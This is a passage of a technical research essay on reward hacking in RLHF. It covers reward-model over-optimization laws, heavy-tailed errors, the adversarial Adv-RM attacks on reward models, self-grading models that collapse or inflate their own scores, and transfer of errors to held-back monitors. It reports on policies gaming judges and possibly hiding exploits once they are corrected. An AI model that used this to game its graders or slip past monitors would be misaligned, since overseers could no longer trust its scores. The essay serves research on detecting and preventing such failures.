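Another argument that query access is weak is that rewards carry too little information for a policy to reconstruct its reward model. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per answer, so a run of a million answers yields at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The reward model might occupy 14 gigabytes (7 billion weights of 16 bits each). Predictable results carry even less information, averaging 0.08 bits each if only 1% of answers pass. A graded score carries more, but one with 16 distinguishable grades still carries at most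 4 bits.

But a policy can exploit a reward model without reconstructing it. Picking out one bad habit from a million candidates takes only about 20 bits. A language model can already repeat a question, pad an answer or leave out the punctuation, so the scores only have to make that habit more likely. The argument therefore limits how much of the reward model the policy can copy during training, but puts a much weaker limit on how badly the policy can exploit it.

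### PPO's critic as a surrogate

An algorithm could get around the limits of scores by learning a model of the reward and searching that instead, as the actor-critic methods for robots do. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common algorithm for RLHF, also trains a critic, which predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. After training on thousands of answers, the critic is a rough surrogate for the reward model on this policy's answers.

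PPO makes little use of the critic in that role. It never differentiates the critic with respect to the words, but compares the critic's predictions before and after each token to judge whether that token turned out better than expected. The critic makes the gradient estimate less noisy and carries information from one answer to the next, but it doesn't indicate which untried words would score higher. This is an inference from how PPO works, not an experimental finding.

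A policy can exploit a reward model without a critic. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used RLOO to find badly overrated answers for three leading reward models. RLOO has no critic and, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt.

### True reward and proxy reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes as training against a reward model continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored their answers.

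They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

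The coefficient α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions at $n = 60{,}000$.

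Best-of-$n$ sampling uses no gradients from either the reward model or the policy, but it still over-optimizes. At equal proxy scores, its gold scores are similar to PPO's, though PPO's gold score peaks somewhat higher. Best-of-$n$ also doesn't have to move far from the initial policy to over-optimize, since choosing the best of $n = 60{,}000$ answers produces a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n \approx 10$ nats, or about 14 bits.

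Gao and colleagues attribute most of the drop in gold score to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the drop. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy score and never fall.

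Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons held up better under optimization, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered little. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If exploitation depended on what the policy knew about its reward model, the larger policy should have exploited it more. The similar results suggest that the training algorithm found the exploits, though a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models were capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

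In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence but did not raise the gold score, so it acted much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

### More comparisons and more optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

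Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and the developers have $M$ comparisons between answers. A policy that moves at most $K$ nats from its starting point can then gain no more than

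$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt. The first term in the braces limits how hard the policy can optimize and the second how much the comparisons can reveal. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, more optimization can't improve the guarantee and only adds risk.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The data clearly show steeply diminishing returns, but for the smallest proxy they don't determine the exact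 formula. The experiments used only best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train any policies.

If the formula holds and $p = 0.5$, doubling the gain that the data can support requires raising the number of preference comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. But the formula assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance, without knowing which answers the policy will come to favor. In practice, they can collect new labels on the answers the policy has started to give.

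### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Whether a KL penalty can contain a reward model's errors depends on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy score into the true value of an answer and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, and light-tailed otherwise.

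Suppose a policy raises the probability of answers that score above some high threshold $t$ to $1/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score goes up by about 1 or more, since it now gets at least $t$ one time in $t$. If $q$ is the original probability of such answers, the cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1/t}{q}.$$

With a light tail such as $q = e^{-t}$, the logarithm grows about as fast as $t$, so the cost stays near 1 nat however extreme the answers are. With a heavy tail such as $q = 1/t^3$, the logarithm grows far more slowly and the cost vanishes:

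| Threshold $t$ | KL cost, light tail ($e^{-t}$) | KL cost, heavy tail ($1/t^3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 10,000 | 1.00 nats | 0.002 nats |

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an enormous average score while staying almost indistinguishable from the original, by very occasionally writing an answer that the reward model wildly overrates, even though its answers are on average no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They prove that such policies exist, but they think training would more often produce other policies. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, then in their theory loosening the penalty improves the answers without limit.

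To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and, for Starling, 16,000 answers written by the chatbot Llama 2. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, they also used Starling's gradients, which requires white-box access, to search for token sequences with unusually high scores.

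The best sequence that the search found scored 2.24, but the chance that Llama 2 would write it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.026, while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. That is more KL divergence than choosing the best of 60,000 answers would add. Training on scores would never have come across the sequence, and the KL penalty would have outweighed the gain in score anyway. In this case, white-box access found a sequence that query access could not, but the sequence would have been of no use to a policy in training.

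That result comes from one search method on one reward model, and a search that favored plausible text might have found something more useful. Light tails don't guarantee good results either. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though open reward models appear light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there were not independent of quality. In their example, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality but makes large errors only on middling answers, so almost all the highest-scoring answers are middling ones that it happened to overrate. They also mention that the reward models used by Gao and colleagues may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

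### Whether fresh labels repair the reward model

Developers rarely use the same reward model throughout training. They can collect new human judgments on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. FAR.AI's essay, which Adam Gleave helped to write, led to a debate between him and Ryan Greenblatt, both AI safety researchers, about how far this solves the problem.

Greenblatt argues that RLHF with fresh labels doesn't need a robust reward model. The reward model only has to be right about the kind of answers the policy currently gives. When the policy finds an error, the bad answers appear in the next batch that people judge, and their judgments correct the reward model. Other errors will always remain, but no policy trains against the same reward model long enough for them to matter. On this view, the only harm from fragility is that RLHF needs more human labels. Greenblatt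 adds that larger models already learn from fewer labels and that companies have strong commercial reasons to continue the trend. The people giving the labels still have to be hard to fool, but he treats that as a separate problem.

Gleave accepts much of this for ordinary RLHF. He thinks that at worst the policy would move from one exploit to the next and end up useless, which is probably not dangerous. His first objection is that people might have to correct nearly every exploit individually. The number of labels needed could then grow exponentially, whereas it would grow only linearly if the reward model generalized well. If growth were exponential, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly. He also points out that researchers have trained other kinds of networks on adversarial examples for years without making them robust, and he sees no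 reason for RLHF to do better by accident.

He expects the number of labels needed to rise as models improve. RLHF today mostly brings out abilities a model already has from earlier training, which takes relatively few labels. Teaching a model to do something better than any person would take many more training steps, and people may not be able to supply labels fast enough. Greenblatt thinks models will more likely keep learning from fewer labels. He also thinks hacked reward models would show up early, as products that work badly, and that companies would fix them.

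The two disagree most about tasks that people can't judge. Greenblatt believes his argument also applies to debate and other schemes in which AI systems help people evaluate answers. Gleave doubts this because the repair depends on a person recognizing the bad answer, which people can't do on these tasks. He sees a possible solution in an AI judge that flags the cases it is uncertain about for closer examination, but a judge that reliably detects the inputs that fool it would be hard to build.

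Gleave worries that a policy rewarded for bad behavior for a while might learn to hide it when the reward model is corrected. Greenblatt doubts that briefly exploiting a reward model would change much about how a policy generalizes. As a precaution, Gleave has suggested training the policy, collecting labels on what it does, then returning it to its earlier state and training it again with the corrected reward model. The final policy would then never have been rewarded for the exploits that people caught, but this would require more computation.

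Gao and colleagues' formula shows why the dispute over cost is hard to settle by theory. If developers cover a total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

For a fixed $d$, every tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds the same amount, $2.3\beta d$, so equal gains require exponentially more rounds. Developers can instead keep the distance per round fixed at some $s$, so that $k = d/s$. The score is then $d(\alpha - \beta\log s)$, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Both results assume that α and β stay the same, meaning that each new reward model is as good around the new policy as the first was around the original one. Greenblatt in effect expects this to hold and Gleave doesn't. Gao and colleagues assumed it without testing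 it.

### Searching for flaws and training them away

Bukharin and colleagues tested parts of both positions with Adv-RM, a method that trains a language model to write answers that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second scores very low. The language model receives only scores from the reward models, not gradients. People then compared these answers with ordinary ones. An attack counted as a success if they preferred the ordinary answer but the target gave the Adv-RM answer a higher score. As a baseline, Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy in the normal way on the target alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best results.

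| Reward model | Success of ordinary training, run too long | Success of Adv-RM | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% | Gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% | No punctuation |

These reward models are among the best on a standard benchmark, and a policy that had only their scores broke each of them most of the time, so scores are evidently enough to find serious flaws. But ordinary training found far fewer, and the over-trained policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM's advantage came from a second reward model, whose low scores showed where the first was likely to be wrong, a signal that standard RLHF doesn't provide.

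Bukharin and colleagues repaired the reward model by adding about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, each paired with a better ordinary answer, and training a new model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their attack stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, although their best results were only slightly better. The process used 672 GPU-hours instead of 224 and needed no new human labels.

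This gives Greenblatt some support, since a thousand examples and three times the computation are far from an exponential increase. But two rounds are too few to show how these requirements grow, and Bukharin and colleagues tested how well the repaired models resist exploitation only with their own attack and in further RLHF runs. Gleave's comparison with earlier adversarial training suggests that a reward model that resists one kind of search may still fail against another. Adding more than about 1,000 examples also made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

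The experiments don't test Gleave's harder case, because anyone can see that an answer without punctuation or with gibberish in the middle is bad. Adv-RM also relies on the two reward models disagreeing, so it offers little help with subtle errors that both make. If both overrate the same answer, the search gets no reward for finding it, and the repair doesn't correct the error.

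## Models that grade their own answers

Developers can have the policy grade its own answers instead of using a separate reward model. The policy and its judge then share weights, so an update that changes how the model writes can also change how it grades. The same answer might score 0.6 at one point in training and 0.8 a thousand updates later.

### The training gradient with shared weights

Since the score now depends on the policy's weights, write it as $r_\theta(x,y)$. The average score is

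$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r_\theta(x,y),$$

and θ appears in both factors, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,y)\right].$$

The first term is the usual score-function gradient, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second term changes the judge so that it scores the same answers higher. Standard derivations omit the second term because they assume $\nabla_\theta r = 0$, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *REAL*.

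Unlike the gradient $\nabla_y r$ used to train image generators, $\nabla_\theta r$ shows how to change the judge but doesn't show which other words would score higher. So even an algorithm that uses both terms has to find better wording by sampling.

Changing the judge isn't always harmful. *REAL* trains a model to grade other models' answers, and its reward is mainly the negative squared difference between the model's predicted grade and a reference grade. If the model predicts 3.8 and the reference is 5, this part of the reward is −1.44, and the second term moves the prediction toward 5, making the judge more accurate. If the reward were the predicted grade itself, the second term would push up the grade of every answer, regardless of quality.

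Even with a reference, the second term made little difference. When training started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, the average correlation with reference grades was 0.673 without the term, 0.679 with it at a hundredth of its proper weight, and 0.667 with it at full weight.

### Live and frozen judges

A developer who lets a model grade itself can train through the judge, using both terms of the gradient. More often, the algorithm treats each score as a plain number and uses only the first term. In that case, the judge can be live, running on the policy's latest weights, or frozen, running on a fixed earlier copy.

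A live judge changes as a side effect of training the policy. If $g$ is the first term of the gradient and η the step size, one update shifts the score of an answer $y$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y)\cdot g.$$

The shift can go either way, and the algorithm doesn't take it into account.

A model with only two adjustable numbers, $u$ and $v$, shows how far apart these arrangements can be. It answers a question with either the correct answer A or the wrong answer B, and it writes B with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. A taste for B also affects its grading, so it gives A a score of $1+v$ and B a score of $u+v$. The number $v$ is general leniency. At $u = v = 0$, the model writes each answer half the time and correctly grades A higher. The two terms of the gradient, with one component for $u$ and one for $v$, are then

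$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla\log\pi\right] = (-0.25,\ 0), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla r\right] = (0.5,\ 1).$$

The first term makes A more common. The second increases leniency, and it also increases $u$, because that improves B's score. One update with a step size of 0.1 has these effects:

| Arrangement | Share of wrong answers | Score of A | Score of B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
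| Training through the judge | 50.6% | 1.1 | 0.125 | 0.606 |
| Live judge, first term only | 49.4% | 1 | −0.025 | 0.494 |
| Frozen judge | 49.4% | 1 | 0 | 0.506 |

Training through the judge raises the average score the most, but it makes the wrong answer, B, more common even though the judge rated B lower than A. With a live judge, the model improves but its average score falls because it now grades B more harshly. A live judge can also reinforce a mistake. If the model started at $u = 2$, it would grade B above A, and the updates would make B both more common and higher-scoring.

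In this example, leniency is a separate parameter that doesn't affect what the model writes, so only the second term can increase it. In a real network, the same weights affect both writing and grading, so a live judge can become more lenient by accident. GRPO cancels out leniency that affects all answers to a prompt equally, so the drift matters only when it favors some answers over others.

### Self-rewarding in rounds

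In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write several answers to each prompt and grade them on a five-point scale. They trained the model to prefer the best answer to the worst, then used the new model to write and grade answers in the next round. Within each round, the policy trains on grades from a frozen copy of the model, which the developers replace before the next round.

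Over two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard chat benchmark, judged by another language model, rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. Its answers also more than doubled in length. Judges of this kind tend to favor long answers, so the win rate may overstate the improvement. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the gains would last. Later experiments that updated the judge at every step ran long enough to show what happens after the initial gains.

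### Agreement as the reward

In mathematics, a model can grade itself without a grading prompt. It answers each question many times and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the most common one. In an idealized version, the reward for answer $i$ is the probability $p_i$ that another attempt would give the same answer. The average reward is then $\sum_i p_i^2$, and the two terms of its gradient are identical:

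$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_i\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, p_i\right] = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla_\theta\, p_i.$$

Leaving out the second term therefore halves the update without changing its direction. For this reward, training on a live judge's scores has the same effect as training through the judge with half the step size.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyze how a policy changes during this kind of training on a single question. If the training does too little to encourage variety, the policy almost always settles on whichever answer was most common at the start, right or wrong. With ten possible answers, a pull toward giving them all equal probability can't prevent this below a strength of 0.1 and always prevents it above about 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on how dominant the leading answer already is.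 Because the pull treats all answers alike, it can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the most common.

They also tested the idea on a small mathematics model by adding a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented the collapse and kept more correct answers among the model's attempts, but the model was right less often on any single attempt.

On one question, a frozen judge would produce the same result, since it would keep rewarding the answer that was most common at the start. The results differ when one model trains on many questions. With a live judge, the model can change which answer is most common, and giving the same answer to every question guarantees perfect agreement. With stored answers from a frozen copy, that strategy earns a reward only on questions where the stored answer matches.

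Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this collapse in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems, sampling 32 answers to each and rewarding those that matched the majority. Accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as in training with correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy of a model trained on correct answers, and then fell sharply. Meanwhile, the agreement reward jumped toward its maximum. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

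When Shafayat and colleagues instead stored the original model's majority answers before training, accuracy reached a similar level and remained stable. Training with a live judge on only the easiest third of the problems also avoided the collapse through three passes over the data, perhaps because solving those problems was easier than finding a way to agree without solving them. Dataset size mattered too. After training on just 30 problems from a mathematics contest, the model answered nearly every problem the same way each time, but its accuracy on those problems stayed high. With so few problems, it could reach agreement on each one separately, without using the same answer for all of them.

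### Confidence as the reward

Another approach rewards a model for being confident. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty, the average over an answer's tokens of

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\right),$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. It is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. Zhao and colleagues chose it because language models tend to be less confident on problems they find difficult.

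The Intuitor paper tests all three ways of using the score. One experiment made self-certainty itself the training objective and followed its gradient. Because the gradient can't pass through the choice of tokens, this in effect uses only the second term, which makes the model more confident in whatever it has already written. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed. The main method, Intuitor, uses a live judge and only the first term. It stayed stable in the paper's experiments, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 61.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 63.6% for training with correct answers.

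The frozen judge did worse than the live one. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen judge gave this familiar text high self-certainty, so the score went up while accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the judge along with the policy prevents this kind of exploitation.

Their own results with larger models weaken that conclusion. With the original settings and a live judge, a 7-billion-parameter model also tended to answer the question and then start on an unrelated problem, and this tendency grew during training. Training worked only after they simplified the prompt, greatly reduced the learning rate and sampled more answers per question.

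Longer training further weakens the link between self-certainty and accuracy. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued to train three models with Intuitor in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. All three improved early and then declined. For two of them, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising. Zhao and colleagues had seen steady improvement on the same Llama model, so the difference probably comes from training length or settings.

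Lu and colleagues also varied which tokens counted toward the reward. Rewarding confidence on only the most certain tenth of tokens produced quick gains and then a large decline. Rewarding it on the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement, and accuracy ended at about 60%. This may be because a model can easily become more certain of already predictable tokens without solving the problem any better.

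In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that performance rose and then fell with every reward they tried that was based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers. They argue that these rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, so the results depend on how often those preferences were right. In their experiments, the timing of the collapse depended more on the initial model than on the details of the method. They also report preliminary evidence that a model can keep improving by checking its own answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving.

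### Why freezing the judge sometimes fails

Freezing the judge stabilized training for Shafayat and colleagues but led to exploitation for Zhao and colleagues, probably because they froze different things. Zhao and colleagues froze a model that scored any text the policy wrote, so the policy could search for text that the model overrated. Shafayat and colleagues stored one answer per question in advance and scored the policy only on whether it matched that answer, which nothing the policy wrote could change.

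Many of the stored answers are wrong, however, so a policy that learns to match all of them will reproduce the original model's most common mistakes. Developers can limit this by updating the answers as the policy improves, but more frequent updates make the judge more like a live one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried a compromise. In one version of their method, a slowly changing copy of the policy, called the teacher, supplies the majority answers. After each step, its weights become

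$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{policy}},$$

with α just below 1. If α were 0.99, for example, a lasting change in the policy's weights would take about 100 steps to reach 63% of its full size in the teacher. The method raises α as training goes on, so the teacher changes fastest at the beginning.

*Co-rewarding* reports stable training where methods with live judges collapsed. The improvement in final accuracy was smaller and less consistent. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the slow teacher scored 80.8% on the 500 mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for a live majority vote, but on a harder contest it scored 14.5%, compared with 15.8%. A slow teacher only delays the feedback between policy and judge, because any behavior that persists in the policy long enough also reaches the teacher.

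### Grading in the same conversation

A model that grades itself often still has its own answer, and sometimes the work behind it, in the conversation, which can affect its judgment even if its weights never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model repeatedly revise essays using grades and comments from a judge that ran on the same model. The judge's ratings diverged from human ratings as the revisions continued, and the size of the gap depended partly on whether the writer and the judge shared the conversation history.

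Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated one cause by having models rate the same action in different contexts. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as a user's submission. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in a later turn that showed the action as the model's own earlier message. They tested ten models on code and computer-use tasks and did not train any of them.

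The software-bug experiments compared the models' ratings of patches with test results. When the model gave its ratings in a new conversation, it rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated its patch in the same response that contained it, and to 92% when it did so in a later turn. Ratings rose most for failing patches. In one experiment, comments hidden in the code had led the model to write insecure patches, and the self-grading format made it five times as likely to approve them.

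Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the effect. It mostly disappeared when models graded other models' work. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, ranked GPT-5's patches correctly 99% of the time even when the conversation presented them as its own. A developer who tests a judge only on other models' answers could therefore overestimate how well it will grade its own.

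In training, such ratings would reduce the difference in reward between good and bad answers, because they inflate the bad ones most. Khullar and colleagues suggest moving the answer to a new conversation before grading it. This largely removes the bias, even though the same weights do the grading. A live judge would still change during training, whatever the format.

### Direct preference optimization

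Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on people's preferences without a separate reward model. As with image generators, the ideal policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference model's outputs by $e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

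where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant for the prompt. Every policy therefore defines an implicit reward, which is higher for answers that have become more likely than they were under the reference model. When a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the constant cancels, and DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

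with $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$.

This is the limiting case of shared weights, since any change in the policy's relative preference for two answers also changes their relative rewards. The training gradient therefore passes through the implicit reward. But the policy can't improve its result by becoming more lenient, because the objective compares two answers and the data determine which should win. Human preferences serve the same purpose here as reference grades do in *REAL*. The policy loses this protection when it labels the pairs itself, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, which also uses DPO.

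However, the data constrain only the answers that people compared. Suppose β = 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer $e^5$ (about 148) times less likely than under the reference model and the rejected one $e^{25}$ times less likely. The quantity in parentheses is 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2, so the implicit reward model gives the preferred answer an 88% chance of winning. The objective has improved even though both answers are now rare. The lost probability must go to other answers, and the data may not show how good those are.

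Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Unintentional Unalignment*. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted Gao and colleagues' curves to such methods and found that answer quality often began to fall during the first pass through the data. Over-optimization can thus come from errors in how the implicit reward extends to answers that nobody compared, even when there is no separate reward model to exploit.

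### What the training algorithm and the model can access

Training through the judge gives the training algorithm more than the usual white-box access, because the algorithm can change the judge's weights as well as read them. If nothing outside the model determines what the scores should be, changing the judge is often the easiest way to raise them. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported under direct optimization fits this explanation.

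With a live judge, the algorithm receives only scores, as it would from a separate reward model. It never computes how to change the judge, but its updates change the judge anyway. The effect depends on the reward. For the idealized agreement reward, the result is the same as training through the judge at half the step size. When the model grades in a new conversation, the effect could be small, or the updates could even make the judge stricter. None of these experiments measured this effect directly.

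If the judge is frozen, the algorithm can only query it. The policy starts with the same weights as the judge, but its weights change during training, so the two become separate models with a shared origin.

The trained model doesn't gain white-box access in any of these arrangements. Its weights contain the judge, or did at the start of training, but it doesn't receive those weights as input and can't compute the gradient of its score while it writes. It could still have an advantage over an outsider if it can predict its own verdicts, but we can't infer that ability from the training gradient.

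## Judges that share training data or a base model with the policy

Even when a judge has its own frozen weights, developers often start it and the policy from the same base model (the network produced by pretraining on a large body of text) or fine-tune them on overlapping data. The policy never receives the judge's weights, but the two models may have learned similar things, including similar mistakes. If they are similar enough, the policy, or another model that shares the judge's base model or training data, could act as a surrogate for the judge.

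A judge that shares training data or a base model with the policy can miss the policy's mistakes even if the policy was never optimized against a judge. For example, if both have learned the same wrong date for a treaty, the judge will accept that date when the policy gives it. Such shared mistakes are called correlated errors. They differ from transfer, in which outputs found by optimizing against one judge also fool another.

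A reward model used in training already scores every answer the policy writes, so a surrogate for it adds little. Transfer matters more for overseers that the policy can't query during training, such as a monitor that developers hold back for a final check.

### Why errors transfer between networks

A year after the query attacks on image classifiers, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation for transfer. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and a feature $f$ assigns a number to each image $x$. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

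$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0,$$

and robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

Some features help a network classify ordinary images but are not robust, meaning that a tiny change to an image can reverse what they indicate. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, so a change that misleads one often misleads the other.

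Ilyas and colleagues checked that these features carry real information. They altered training photographs slightly so that a standard classifier assigned each one to a different class, then relabeled the photographs with that class. A photograph that any person would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabeled photographs still classified unaltered photographs well, so the faint changes must contain patterns that help to identify real cats.

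"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust classifier. Ordinary training on this set produced a much more robust network. So vulnerability to adversarial examples comes partly from the data, and two judges trained on the same data can share it even if nothing else connects them.

The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention some, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that exploit no useful feature, and there is less reason to expect these to transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features depend on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, which would make the overlap between networks less surprising. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Text can't change imperceptibly, so in a reward model for text, the nearest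 equivalent of a fragile feature is probably a visible trait that often accompanies good answers, such as length.

The earlier toy comparison, in which an estimate from $n$ scored outputs had a cosine of about $\sqrt{n/(n+1000)}$ with the true gradient, gives a rough idea of what a surrogate is worth. If a surrogate's gradient has cosine $c$ with the judge's, it is as good as an estimate from

$$n = 1000\,\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}$$

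scored outputs. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part that both share and an unrelated part of equal length. The cosine is then 0.5, and one look at the surrogate is worth about 333 queries to the judge. A cosine of 0.9 would be worth about 4,300. But the surrogate's error is always in the same direction, so it doesn't average out over many steps as the noise in scores does. A long search against a surrogate may therefore end up exploiting flaws that the judge doesn't have.

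### Shared mistakes without a search

Measuring how similar two models' mistakes are is harder than it looks, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). For multiple-choice questions, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

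Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over questions, if each picks an answer at random according to its own stated probabilities. The term $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and every question has $m$ options, then

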